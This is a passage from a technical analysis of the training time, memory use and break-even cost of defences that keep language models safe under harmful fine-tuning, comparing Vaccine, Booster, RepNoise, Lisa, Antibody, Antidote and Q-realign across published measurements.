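Here r is the loss on generic refusals to the harmful prompts, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", and the formula evaluates it at the weights w′ that the simulated attack has moved. Minimising it trains the model to go on refusing after a harmful step. Whereas Booster fixes λ in advance, Antibody recalculates λₜ at every step. Writing p for the gradient of the bracketed penalty, the rule is

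λₜ = max { 0, ξ − (p · ∇f) / ‖p‖² }

with ξ = 5 in the experiments. If learning the safe answers already reduces the penalty enough, λₜ falls to zero and the penalty has no influence on that update.

The equations require four gradients: the safe one, the harmful one at the current weights, and both the harmful and the refusal gradients at the moved weights. The last two can't share a backward pass, because λₜ depends on the harmful gradient and the software must compute λₜ before combining any gradients. For the same reason, the gradients of f and of the penalty must stay separate until the end of the update, so the software can't accumulate everything in one running sum.

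On an A100, alignment in the Antibody experiments took 5.81 hours and used 64.55 GB of memory, compared with 1.00 hour and 53.68 GB for SFT. The refusal term does seem worth the pass it requires. In tests on mathematics problems with 20 per cent harmful data, and with the fine-tuning part of the defence already in use, adding the term lowered the harmful score from 4.4 to 1.2, and accuracy rose slightly.

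### Why three passes can take five times as long

Antibody reports new measurements of Vaccine and Booster that can be used to check the counts. The table gives alignment time relative to SFT in the same experiment.

| Method | Passes | Huang and colleagues | *Antibody* | Yi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 2 | 1.96 | 1.98 | – |
| Booster | 3 | 3.44 | 5.09 | – |
| CTRAP | 3 | – | – | 2.8 |
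| Antibody | 4 | – | 5.81 | – |

The count correctly predicts Vaccine's training time in both experiments. Booster took 15 per cent longer than predicted in one experiment and 70 per cent longer in the other.

Vaccine puts the same safe batch through the model twice, so its two passes take about the same time. Booster runs two of its three passes on harmful examples, which can take longer to process because their sequences can be longer. A refusal can be a single sentence, while a harmful answer may run to several paragraphs. If a harmful pass takes r times as long as a safe one, Booster's ratio is 1 + 2r. The two measurements then give r = 1.22 and r = 2.05.

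The other defences fit this explanation reasonably well. CTRAP's ratio is below three, and its alignment data was half safety examples and half ordinary conversations from UltraChat. If the conversations were longer than the safety examples, they would have slowed the normal SFT pass, so the harmful pass would have added less time than an SFT pass takes. Antibody's refusal pass made it take 0.72 hours longer than Booster in the same experiment. This is less than the hour that SFT took, as expected when the answers are short stock refusals.

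Length probably doesn't explain everything, though. Both sets of Booster measurements used harmful examples from the BeaverTails collection, so a harmful pass should not have taken 1.2 times as long as a safe one in one experiment and twice as long in the other. The batch sizes also differed (10 versus 16), which changes the amount of padding, but that seems unlikely to have so large an effect. One implementation may also have been slower at changing the weights or storing gradients, but neither paper breaks the time down far enough to tell.

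For planning, counting tokens is better than counting passes. The relevant ratio is the number of positions the GPU processes across all passes of one update, including padding, divided by the number in an SFT update. If safe batches average 150 positions per example and harmful ones 200, Booster's three passes process 550 positions per example, 3.7 times as many as SFT. Given the ratio of 5.09 in the Antibody experiments, a budget for Booster should allow for a ratio of five until a trial run on the developer's own data has shown a lower one.

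### What the extra memory contains

Booster's peak memory is 8.53 GB higher than SFT's. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to three stored gradients and one batch of harmful data, and Yi and colleagues explain CTRAP's 6.72 GB the same way. Readers can check this explanation by calculating the size of a gradient from the number of trained parameters.

A LoRA adapter of rank 32 on a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 262,144 parameters. Akram and colleagues adapted three such matrices in each of Llama2-7B's 32 layers, the query, key and value matrices of the attention mechanism. If Booster's runs adapted the same ones, the sum is:

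- 96 matrices × 262,144 parameters = 25.2 million parameters
- one gradient at 4 bytes per parameter = 101 MB
- three gradients = 302 MB

That is about 3.5 per cent of 8.53 GB. The conclusion doesn't depend on which matrices Huang and colleagues chose. Adapters on all seven large matrices of every layer would have 80 million parameters, and three gradients would still take only 0.96 GB. SFT already stores one of these gradients, so only two are extra.

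The harmful batch is smaller still. The software stores text as token numbers, and ten sequences of 512 tokens, with their labels and padding masks, take up little more than 0.1 MB. So the stated explanation accounts for at most about a tenth of the increase.

Antibody's measurements also suggest that the gradients take up little memory. In that experiment, Booster's memory peaked at 64.36 GB and Antibody's at 64.55 GB, although Antibody uses one more pass and one more gradient. If three gradients took up 8.53 GB, each would take up about 2.8 GB, and Antibody should have needed that much more than Booster. It needed 0.19 GB more, which is about the size of one or two gradients of 101 MB.

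The activations of the harmful batch are a more likely cause. When the passes run in turn, peak memory depends on the largest pass, not the sum of them. The formula for activations without stored attention comparisons gives about 4.5 MB per token position in Llama2-7B, or 45 MB for a batch of ten. Harmful batches would therefore add 8.5 GB if their longest example were about 190 tokens longer than the longest safe one. Nobody has published the lengths, but Booster's table shows that a change of data can have an effect of this size. With the same model and batch size, memory peaked at 49.33 GB during alignment with SFT and at 40.01 GB during the later fine-tuning.

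A comparison across batch sizes gives weaker support. Gradient memory doesn't depend on batch size, while activation memory grows with it. In the Antibody experiments, which used batches of 16 and the same adapter rank, Booster added 10.68 GB instead of 8.53 GB. If the extra memory were all activations, it would have been about 13.6 GB for identical data. However, overlapping examples were removed from the datasets in those experiments, so the longest sequences may have differed too.

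Some of the increase could also be memory that the software reserved but wasn't using. Booster alternates between batches of different shapes, which tends to fragment GPU memory.

RepNoise's 23.14 GB is too large for any of these explanations alone. SFT's peak memory consists of about 14 GB of weights and some 35 GB of other data, probably mostly activations. An implementation that held the activations of a safe and a harmful batch at the same time could easily add 20 GB or more, and a loss that compares representations might well require this. Without a breakdown of the memory, this explanation is a guess.

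A developer can find the cause of the additional memory with two short trials of Booster. The first uses the safe batch in the harmful passes as well. The model learns nothing useful from this, but if the additional memory mostly disappears, sequence length was responsible. The second cuts the harmful examples to the length of the longest safe one. This would also lower peak memory in a real run, but the simulated attack would then use only the beginning of long harmful answers, and nobody has measured how much that weakens the defence.

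A smaller problem is that restoring the weights can introduce rounding errors. Akram and colleagues add back what they subtracted to avoid keeping a second copy of the weights. But they trained in a 16-bit format, where subtracting a small number and adding it again doesn't always return the original value, and the errors could build up over thousands of updates. With LoRA, a saved copy of the adapters takes about 100 MB even at 32 bits, so there is little reason to take the risk.

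Storing extra gradients takes far more memory in full-parameter fine-tuning than with LoRA. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each gradient takes 14 GB at 16 bits. SFT needs 112 GB before activations. Keeping three gradients instead of one would add 28 GB, and saving a copy of the 16-bit weights would add another 14 GB. The implementation that stores only two gradients would save 14 GB, compared with about 100 MB with LoRA.

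## Comparing published measurements across model sizes

Most published cost measurements come from models with about 7 billion parameters. The 2024 Vaccine paper has the widest comparison across sizes. Huang and colleagues ran SFT, Vaccine and RepNoise on four OPT models, an open family that Meta released in 2022, using one H100 with 80 GB of memory.

### The OPT measurements

| Parameters (billions) | SFT memory (GB) | Vaccine memory (GB) | RepNoise memory (GB) | SFT step (s) | Vaccine step (s) | RepNoise step (s) |
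|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 5.586 | 5.596 | 8.962 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 2.7 | 10.814 | 10.830 | 17.453 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 6.7 | 25.469 | 25.492 | 40.017 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 13 | 48.824 | 48.863 | 76.027 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Vaccine uses at most 0.04 GB more memory than SFT, and its steps take 1.8 to 2.0 times as long. RepNoise uses 1.56 to 1.61 times as much memory as SFT, and its steps take 2.2 to 2.4 times as long. The step times are rounded to a hundredth of a second, which is too coarse to show a trend across model sizes. At 1.3 billion parameters, for example, RepNoise's true time ratio could be from 2.1 to 2.6.

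Since the memory ratio hardly changes, the gap in gigabytes grows with model size. RepNoise adds 3.4 GB at 1.3 billion parameters and 27.2 GB at 13 billion, where it uses 76 of the card's 80 GB. At the same rate per parameter, RepNoise would fit on the card up to about 14 billion parameters, and SFT and Vaccine up to about 21 billion. A developer who tries RepNoise only on the smallest model would see about 3 GB of extra memory use and could easily conclude that memory isn't a problem.

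The extra memory is close to the size of a second set of 16-bit weights, which would take 2.6 GB for the smallest model and 26 GB for the largest. At every size, the measured extra memory is 0.8 to 1.2 GB above that figure. Huang and colleagues give no breakdown, so the match may be a coincidence, but a second set of weights would explain why the ratio is so steady. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), which introduces a version of Vaccine that trains only some layers, instead attributes the extra memory to RepNoise having to keep activations for the harmful and the safe examples at the same time. That explanation fits the OPT figures less well, because activations for a given batch grow with the number of layers times the hidden size. This product is only 4.2 times as large in the 13-billion model as in the 1.3-billion one, while the extra memory is eight times as large.

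The step times are a poor basis for predicting how long a step would take on larger models. The largest model needs ten times as many operations per step as the smallest, but its SFT steps took only twice as long. Step times instead rose with the number of layers. The four models have 24, 32, 32 and 40 layers, and an SFT step took 2.5 to 3 milliseconds per layer on all of them. This is typical of an underused GPU, which spends most of each step starting operations rather than doing arithmetic.

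Vaccine's extra memory suggests that the batches were small. If that memory holds only the stored disturbance, at 2 bytes per number, the gaps in the table correspond to about 90 to 100 token positions at every model size. The same calculation gives 420 to 460 positions for the paper's A100 measurements, so the H100 runs may have processed one sequence per step, compared with five on the A100.

With larger batches, time grows roughly in line with the number of parameters. In *Pharmacist* (2025), which is mainly about choosing the most useful safety examples, alignment by SFT on 5,000 examples in batches of 10 took 1.32 hours on Llama2-7B and 1.73 hours on Gemma-2-9B.

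### Why the tables disagree

The reported running time of RepNoise is 2.3, 3.3 or 5 times that of SFT, depending on the paper. Reported memory use also varies, but by less.

| Source | Model | Adapter rank | SFT memory (GB) | RepNoise memory relative to SFT | RepNoise time relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Vaccine paper | OPT, 1.3 to 13 billion | 8 | 5.6–48.8 | 1.56–1.61 | 2.2–2.4 |
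| *Targeted Vaccine* | Llama2-7B | 8 | 33.8 | 1.34 | – |
| Huang and colleagues, Booster paper | Llama2-7B | 32 | 49.3 | 1.47 | 5.0 |
| *Pharmacist* | Llama2-7B | 32 | 28.1 | – | 3.3 |

Adapter rank explains very little of this. Going from rank 32 to rank 8 on Llama2-7B would save only about 0.3 GB. The Booster and *Pharmacist* experiments used the same rank but got ratios of 5.0 and 3.3.

The ratio between two methods' training times is the same whether a table gives seconds per step or hours for a whole run, as long as both methods run for the same number of steps. In *Pharmacist*, RepNoise took 4.30 hours on 5,000 examples and 9.96 hours on 11,604, 3.3 times as long as SFT in both cases.

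Published running times are hard to compare because researchers choose how long each method runs. The original RepNoise recipe, in *Representation Noising* (2024), makes one pass through 10,000 pairs of examples in batches of 8, or 1,250 updates. The Booster comparison ran RepNoise for 10,000 updates, and at the speed measured there, the original recipe would take about 20 minutes. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) shortened TAR, a defence that simulates long attacks, to 250 outer steps to match the other methods' budget, so TAR's running time there partly reflects the budget the researchers chose. Akram and colleagues give only a total of about three hours for all their experiments on one A100, so their paper can't be used to compare methods.

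Batch size and sequence length probably explain most of the low OPT ratio. When a GPU spends its time starting operations, a pass on long harmful answers takes barely longer than a pass on short refusals. RepNoise also computes a penalty at every layer, as *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes, usually by comparing samples in pairs. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples, so the added work is negligible for a batch of one but could become noticeable for a batch of ten.

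The type of safety data may account for part of the difference between 3.3 and 5.0. *Pharmacist* used safe answers from BeaverTails, while the Booster experiments used a version of BeaverTails that Domenic Rosati and co-authors had enriched. If the original safe answers are longer, an SFT step takes longer and the harmful passes add less time relative to it. Two other results fit this explanation. SFT took 1.30 hours in *Pharmacist* and 0.54 hours in the Booster experiments, for the same number of updates. Booster's own ratio was also lower, at 3.1, almost exactly the ratio expected from its three passes.

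But longer answers should also have raised memory use, and *Pharmacist* reports 43 per cent less for SFT. So the software must have differed too, or the researchers measured memory differently. Recomputing activations, for example, could explain both the lower memory use and the longer run. Implementation can greatly affect running time. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes a post-fine-tuning defence that took about half as long to run when one part of the algorithm moved to a GPU.

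Faster hardware shortens the training steps of every method, so it affects a method's time relative to SFT much less than the time itself. A card's capacity, however, can distort memory figures. The *Targeted Vaccine* experiments used an A6000 with 48 GB. RepNoise peaked at 45.28 GB on Llama2-7B and 45.15 GB on Qwen2-7B, although SFT needed 33.76 and 28.15 GB. The RepNoise peaks are similar and both near the card's limit, which suggests that the software reserved most of the available memory. The ratios to SFT of 1.34 and 1.60 may therefore reflect the A6000's capacity more than the memory RepNoise needs.

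Some of the disagreement could be error. *Antibody* reports that ordinary fine-tuning takes 0.26 hours after alignment with SFT or Booster but 0.16 hours after Vaccine, though the job should be nearly the same. A ratio from a single run could easily be off by a similar proportion.

Vaccine is the exception, with a ratio between 1.8 and 2.1 in all of these papers, because both of its passes use the same batch and any change in the data, card or software affects them equally. Published ratios are most reliable for defences that use the same data as SFT.

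### Carrying a published figure over to another model

1. Check that the defence's running time grows with the length of training. *Q-realign* (2026) describes a repair that takes 1.4 GPU-hours on a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.9 on a 9-billion one, however many updates the fine-tuning took. For a defence like that, use the hours and adjust them for model size. For Vaccine, Booster and RepNoise, use a ratio.
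2. Divide the defence's figure by the SFT figure from the same table. Mixing tables gives nonsense: RepNoise's 2.69 hours from the Booster paper divided by the 1.30 hours for SFT in *Pharmacist* is 2.1, less than either paper's own ratio.
3. Measure SFT on the target model, with the batch size and maximum length of the planned run, or estimate it if the hardware isn't available yet. Keep the batch size the same for the defence. In the *Antibody* experiments, batches of 16 fitted on an 80 GB card for the 7-billion-parameter models, but Gemma-2-9B needed batches of 10.
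4. Collect the ratios from every experiment with similar batches and use the whole range. The OPT time ratios belong in it only if the planned batches are tiny.
5. Multiply, then compare the result in gigabytes with the memory of the cards.
6. Test the ratio on a smaller model from the same family, using the real safety and harmful data. This removes the uncertainty about sequence lengths, which is probably the largest one.

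A test on a small model can still give a misleading result. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) compares two ways of training models against simulated attacks on their internal representations. On a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the method that needs fewer operations took 31.8 per cent less time, almost exactly the saving predicted by counting operations. On a 3-billion-parameter model it took only 12.7 per cent less time. The paper attributes the shortfall from the predicted saving to fixed overheads, such as starting operations on the GPU. If possible, the test should use two model sizes. The difference between the two ratios then gives a rough idea of the error.

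### An estimate for 70 billion parameters

Nobody appears to have published time or memory measurements of Vaccine, Booster or RepNoise on a model with more than 13 billion parameters. The newer measurements in *Antibody*, *Pharmacist* and *Q-realign* come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the largest model measured is still in the 2024 OPT table. Any figure for a 70-billion-parameter model is an extrapolation to at least five times the largest measured size.

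Suppose a developer aligns a Llama-type model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192. The run uses LoRA and makes 10,000 updates, each on ten sequences of 512 tokens. SFT then needs roughly 255 GB of memory, with 140 GB for the 16-bit weights and about 114 GB for the activations. At four operations per parameter per token, the run takes 20 GPU-hours on H100s at 20 per cent utilisation, or 40 at 10 per cent.

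| Method | Memory relative to SFT | Memory (GB) | Time relative to SFT | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 255 | 1 | 20–40 |
| Vaccine | 1.03 | 262 | 2 | 40–80 |
| Booster | 1.17–1.20 | 299–306 | 3.1–5.1 | 62–204 |
| RepNoise | 1.34–1.61 | 342–411 | 3.3–5.0 | 66–200 |

Vaccine's memory figure comes from the size of its perturbation, about 6.7 GB here. This is far more than the 0.04 GB in the OPT table because each batch here has about fifty times as many token positions. The other ratios come from the published measurements.

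Four 80 GB cards have 320 GB in total, which is enough for SFT and Vaccine. Booster would leave only about 14 to 21 GB across all four for temporary buffers and fragmentation, so a fifth card would be safer. RepNoise needs five or six cards. If its extra memory is the size of a second set of weights, that would add 140 GB and bring its total to about 395 GB, towards the upper end of the range.

The time estimates are much less certain, and the highest figure for Booster is more than three times the lowest. More than half of that spread comes from uncertainty about utilisation, which a short SFT trial on the actual cards would remove. The rest comes from disagreement between papers, and resolving it would require a trial of the defence itself.

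The ratios in the table come from runs that fitted on a single card, so they may not hold when the model is split across several. Each pass then has to collect the weights from the other cards again. If that communication takes up most of the time, the length of the harmful answers matters less and Booster's ratio should be closer to three. The table also assumes LoRA. Full-parameter fine-tuning would need 1,120 GB before activations, and none of these memory ratios would apply to it.

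Tuning could easily take more GPU-hours than the final run. Huang and colleagues set ρ, the size of Vaccine's disturbance, to 5 in the Booster comparison. *Pharmacist* used 2, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* chose 20 after trying eight values from 0.1 to 200. Eight full alignment runs at 70 billion parameters would take 320 to 640 GPU-hours. Searching on a smaller model would take far fewer GPU-hours, but none of these papers tests whether the best value changes with model size.

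## Choosing whether to pay before, during or after each fine-tuning run

Booster could take up to about 200 GPU-hours on a 70-billion-parameter model, but the developer would run it only once for that model. A company that hosts fine-tuning can instead apply a defence during or after each fine-tuning job. Either may add little compute to a single job, but the total grows with the number of jobs and eventually exceeds the compute needed for a one-time defence. How soon that happens depends on how much the defence adds to each job, and the published figures differ widely.

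### Lisa, and why its cost seems to vary

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) returns to safety training at regular intervals during the customer's run. Its first version simply alternates between training on safe answers to harmful questions and training on the customer's data. In a test where 10 per cent of the customer's data was harmful, ordinary SFT led to a harmful score of 51.6. Alternating 500 safety steps with 500 customer steps lowered it to 46.0, but half the steps then used safety data. With 100 safety steps for every 900 customer steps, the score was 48.4, hardly better than with no defence.

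They found that the weights were moving too far in each phase, so they added a penalty on the distance. During a customer phase, Lisa minimises

u(w) + (ρ/2) ‖w − w₀‖²

where u(w) is the loss on the customer's data, w₀ is the weights at the end of the previous safety phase, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Safety phases use the same penalty, measured from the end of the previous customer phase. With ρ = 1 and the 100-to-900 split, the harmful score fell to 40.2 and accuracy barely changed.

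Lisa's penalty is a sum over the trained parameters, so it needs no additional pass through the model. A thousand steps took 125.11 seconds with Lisa, 8.3 per cent longer than the 115.53 seconds with SFT. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) and three other papers also timed Lisa.

| Source | Ordinary run (hours) | Time added by Lisa (hours) | Memory added by Lisa (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
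| Huang and colleagues, Lisa paper | 0.03 | 0.003 | 3.14 |
| Huang and colleagues, Booster paper | 0.10 | 0.00 | 5.34 |
| *Antibody* | 0.26 | 0.00 | 13.77 |
| Huang and colleagues, Antidote paper | 0.78 | 0.02 | 19.89 |
| *Q-realign*, 7-billion-parameter model | 14.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Most of the gap between zero and 2.2 hours comes from the difference in run length. Fine-tuning took six minutes in the Booster comparison, so an extra 8.3 per cent would be 30 seconds, which may not show in a table rounded to the nearest hundredth of an hour. The run in the Q-realign comparison was 145 times as long, so the same percentage would add about 1.2 hours.

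Length doesn't explain the whole difference, because 2.2 hours is 15 per cent of 14.5 hours, and 8.3 per cent would be only 1.2 hours. The rest may come from how the researchers counted steps. The Lisa paper timed 1,000 steps of each method, so each safety step replaced a customer step. If the Q-realign experiments kept all the customer steps and added safety steps on top, a 100-to-900 split would add 11 per cent alone. *Q-realign* doesn't specify this, so this explanation is a guess. 15 per cent is the safer assumption for a budget.

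The memory figures are harder to reconcile. Huang and colleagues attribute their 3.14 GB increase to the stored copy of the weights that the penalty requires, but plain alternation added 2.88 GB without such a copy. Long safety examples may explain the extra memory in some cases. In the Antibody experiments, Lisa's peak during fine-tuning was 53.87 GB, almost the same as the 53.68 GB that SFT needed for the original safety training. But this explanation does not fit the Antidote experiments, where safety training took only 35.45 GB and Lisa took 52.95 GB.

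Lisa can also prevent the model from learning a small task. With 1,000 examples of a sentiment task, Huang and colleagues measured 33.7 per cent accuracy with Lisa and 94.7 per cent with SFT. The Lisa paper reports 91.3 per cent for the same number of examples, but with a smaller adapter and a lower learning rate. A company would therefore have to check Lisa's effect on accuracy with its own settings.

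### Changing how much each example counts

To decide how much each example counts, Antibody's fine-tuning stage compares the probability that the model assigns to the customer's answer y, given the prompt x, with the probability of a stock refusal:

r(x, y) = log [ π(y | x) / π(refusal | x) ]

A model that is still safe should give refusals a relatively high probability on harmful prompts, which makes r low. At every step, Antibody turns the scores in a batch into weights that add up to one, and multiplies each example's gradient by its weight. The method relies on the model being well aligned at the start, which Antibody's alignment stage is meant to ensure.

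Calculating the refusal probability requires a forward pass on the prompt and the refusal, but no backward pass. With LoRA, a forward pass takes about half as many operations as a forward and backward pass together, so the run should take at most about 50 per cent longer if refusals are no longer than the customer's answers. The measured run took 77 per cent longer, increasing from 0.26 to 0.46 hours on an A100, and used 2.43 GB more memory. The larger increase in time may have occurred because the software calculated the probability of the customer's answer separately instead of reusing the result from the training pass.

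In a test on mathematics problems with 20 per cent harmful data, adding the weights to the first part of Antibody's alignment method lowered the harmful score from 13.0 to 4.4. Accuracy also fell, from 16.0 to 13.8 per cent, so the weighting seems to limit learning from some harmless examples too.

Bayesian Data Scheduler, which Zixuan Hu and co-authors published in 2025, also treats examples differently according to how safe they appear. According to *Antibody*, it infers a probability distribution for each example's safety and uses these distributions to schedule the data during fine-tuning. It doesn't simulate attacks, but its estimates apply only to one customer's examples, so the company has to make new ones for each dataset. The comparisons in the table above don't include its running time or memory, so a company would need a trial run to estimate either.

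Panacea, from Yibo Wang and co-authors (2025), uses much more compute. It computes a perturbation of the model during fine-tuning, which takes several passes per update, and uses it to restore safety afterwards. *Q-realign* reports that Panacea added 33.8 GPU-hours to the 14.5 that SFT took on the 7-billion-parameter model, and 46.1 to the 19.5 it took on a 9-billion-parameter model. Although Panacea restores safety after fine-tuning, the compute it needs grows with the length of the run, like that of a fine-tuning-stage defence.

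### Repairing the finished model

Antidote is a post-fine-tuning defence that sets some of the model's weights to zero. It runs harmful examples through the fine-tuned model and scores each weight by its absolute value multiplied by the size of the inputs it receives. It then removes the weights with the highest average scores, which are supposed to be the most responsible for harmful answers. Huang and colleagues used 2,000 harmful examples and removed 5 to 20 per cent of the weights, depending on the task.

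Because the scores need only forward computations, the repair took just 0.04 hours (about 2.4 minutes) on an H100. It used 22.35 GB of memory, compared with 33.06 GB for fine-tuning. However, the protection was weak. Across four tasks, the average harmful score fell from 77.7 to 65.0, so nearly two-thirds of answers were still unsafe. Accuracy on mathematics problems also fell, from 21.9 to 16.1 per cent.

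Another result casts doubt on whether Antidote finds harmful weights. Choosing the weights to remove with harmless examples instead of harmful ones raised the average harmful score by only 1.1 points. Much of the benefit may come from removing large weights in general, which would also explain the loss of accuracy.

Q-realign combines the repair with quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits so that the model needs less memory in use. Many companies quantise a model before deploying it anyway. The method has two parts:

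1. For each layer of the original aligned model, train a simple linear classifier to separate the activations of harmless and harmful prompts. This takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the classifiers work for every model fine-tuned from that base.
2. Quantise the fine-tuned model one layer at a time. The software adjusts the scaling and clipping of the numbers so that harmless prompts produce nearly the same activations as before, while harmful ones move further to the harmful side of the classifier. This part uses 150 harmful and 50 harmless examples.

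The 1.4 and 1.9 GPU-hours given earlier for models with 7 and 9 billion parameters are for the second part, on A6000 cards. On a faster RTX 4090, the smaller model takes about 40 minutes. A company that was already going to quantise the model would have spent some of this time anyway, but *Q-realign* doesn't report how long ordinary quantisation takes.

The same paper tested several defences on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on a mix of 90 per cent everyday instructions and 10 per cent harmful ones. One defence, PTST, leaves out the safety prompt (a standing instruction to behave safely) during fine-tuning and adds it when the model is in use.

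| Method | Extra GPU-hours, 7 billion parameters | Peak memory (GB) | Harmful score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 28.3 | 44.2 |
| PTST | 0 | 28.3 | 15.0 |
| Lisa | 2.2 | 29.1 | 16.9 |
| Panacea | 33.8 | 31.1 | 21.4 |
| Q-realign | 1.4 | 7.0 | 8.7 |

Panacea took about 15 times as much extra computation as Lisa and protected the model less well. PTST did better than either without any extra training, so it makes sense to try it first. Q-realign had the lowest harmful score, although its developers ran the comparison and may have tuned it more carefully than the others. Its 7 GB of memory covers only the repair, so the company still needs 28.3 GB for the fine-tuning. Q-realign's result also depends on 8-bit quantisation. With 4-bit weights, the harmful score rose to 13.6 and accuracy fell from 47.8 to 45.4 per cent.

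Q-realign takes 1.4 hours however long the fine-tuning run was, so it suits long runs best. At the rates in this comparison, it adds less time than Lisa when ordinary fine-tuning lasts more than about nine hours, and less than Panacea when it lasts more than about 36 minutes. After a 15-minute job, the repair would take more than five times as long as the fine-tuning.

A company can also do part of the extra computation when people use the model. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) keep the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attach a small network that determines whether to refuse each prompt. A second network generates the small one from the fine-tuned model's activations, so each new model needs only some calibration prompts and one forward pass through the generator. Harmful response rates fell from 19–31 per cent to below 1 per cent. But the developer first has to train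 the generator, and Aliev and colleagues did this using 18 fine-tuned models with a separately trained safety network for each. The attached network has 3 to 4 per cent as many parameters as the main model and adds some computation to every request.

### The break-even calculation

For a one-time defence and a recurring one, the calculation is

break-even number of runs = one-time extra cost / extra cost per run

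Booster added 1.32 hours to safety training, and Antibody's weighting adds 0.20 hours to each fine-tuning run, so Booster adds less time in total from the seventh run onwards (1.32 / 0.20 = 6.6). These figures come from different experiments. The hardware apparently differed too, since ordinary safety training took nearly twice as long in the Antibody experiments, with the same base model and adapter rank and nearly the same amount of data.

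*Antibody* also timed Booster on its own hardware, where Booster added 4.09 hours. This raises the break-even point from seven runs to 21. The figure of seven is a rough guide, so a company should time both methods on the same GPUs.

The number of runs is also a poor unit when runs differ in length. The weighting adds 0.20 hours to a run with 1,000 examples and 20 passes through the data, but would add about two hours for a customer with 10,000 examples. Its relative overhead of 77 per cent is a better measure. On that basis, Booster breaks even after 1.7 hours of ordinary fine-tuning with the figure from its own paper, or 5.3 hours with the one from the Antibody experiments, and a single large customer could exceed either.

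Defences applied after fine-tuning differ widely in how long they take. Antidote takes 0.04 hours per model, so it would have to repair 33 models to match Booster's extra 1.32 hours. Q-realign would exceed that time on the first model. Both comparisons again use times measured on different hardware.

For a large service, the one-time defence uses far less computing time than a defence that adds work to every fine-tuning request. Adding 0.20 GPU-hours to each of a million requests would take 200,000 GPU-hours.

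A company can also combine a one-time defence with a recurring one that adds little time to each run. *Antibody* tested Booster followed by Lisa on three models, and the average harmful scores were 1.8, 1.7 and 2.7, compared with 1.3, 0.7 and 4.7 for Antibody. Alignment took 5.09 hours for the combination and 5.81 for Antibody, and Lisa added no measurable time to the short runs in that experiment. Antibody added 0.20 hours per run, and its harmful scores were lower by about a point at most on two models and two points higher on the third.

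### What the formula leaves out

A company has to repeat a one-time defence for each new base model it adopts, and the count of fine-tuning runs towards break-even starts again. A service that offers ten base models therefore needs enough customers on each one. The search for good settings also raises the break-even point. If finding them for Booster takes five alignment runs, the extra time grows from 1.32 to about 8.8 hours, and the break-even point rises from 7 fine-tuning runs to 44.

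Post-fine-tuning defences have an advantage because the company needs them only for models that it deploys. If a customer tries ten learning rates and keeps one model, Lisa or Antibody would add computation to all ten runs, while Antidote or Q-realign would be needed only for the model the customer keeps. The company could also test finished models and repair only the unsafe ones, though the tests take some computing time too.

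The formula also counts an hour of safety training the same as an hour of a customer's run. Customers don't notice longer safety training, but they do wait longer when Antibody's weighting lengthens a 16-minute job to 28 minutes. Similarly, Booster needs a card with more memory only during alignment, but a defence repeated for every job makes each one more expensive if it no longer fits on the usual card.

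The calculation also leaves out whether the defences protect equally well and whether the protection lasts. In the Antidote experiments, models aligned with Vaccine and RepNoise had harmful scores of 81.5 and 77.9 after an attack, compared with 79.4 for SFT. The one-time computation therefore gave almost no protection in those experiments, regardless of how many fine-tuning runs shared it.

Sometimes the company cannot choose the stage. Only an alignment-stage defence can protect released weights. When a company receives a model that somebody else has already fine-tuned, only a repair, or a filter such as HyperSafe's, is practical. Aliev and colleagues list Vaccine, an alignment-stage defence, as needing a full training run for each such model, since the company would have to align the base model again and then repeat the fine-tuning, for which it may not have the data.

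## Using low-rank adapters, and the costs they leave

Most defence measurements so far come from LoRA runs, so the published figures already include LoRA's savings, and a budget can't subtract them again. Those figures mostly reflect the frozen weights, the activations and the repeated passes.

### How LoRA works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that fine-tuning changes a weight matrix in only a few independent directions. They freeze the original matrix W and train two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes with

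W + (α/r) BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. The rank r limits how many directions the change to W can have, and the constant α sets its scale. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. After training, the developer can add the scaled product BA to W, which leaves the model with its original size and speed. Until then, switching off the adapter restores the original model, which some preference objectives need as a reference.

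With rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of each of Llama2-7B's 32 layers, the count is:

- one matrix: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters
- 64 matrices: about 4.2 million parameters, or 0.06 per cent of the model

In Vaccine, Huang and colleagues train one adapter on the attention modules during alignment, merge it into the model, and then load a new one for the customer's task.

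Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, and many later papers did the same. Newer evidence suggests that this is a poor choice. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices of Llama-3.1-8B learned less well than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward matrices, though each set had about 0.25 billion parameters. Adapting all seven large matrices in each layer of Llama2-7B at rank 8 would take 20 million parameters in total and only about 0.25 GB more memory than adapting two, a small enough increase that a developer using Vaccine could try it.

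### What happens to memory

Adam's 16 bytes per parameter now apply only to the adapters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the account becomes:

| Item | Full-parameter (GB) | LoRA, rank 8 on two matrices per layer (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (16-bit) | 14 | 14.01 |
| Gradients | 14 | 0.01 |
| Optimiser state and master copy | 84 | 0.05 |
| Total before activations | 112 | 14.07 |

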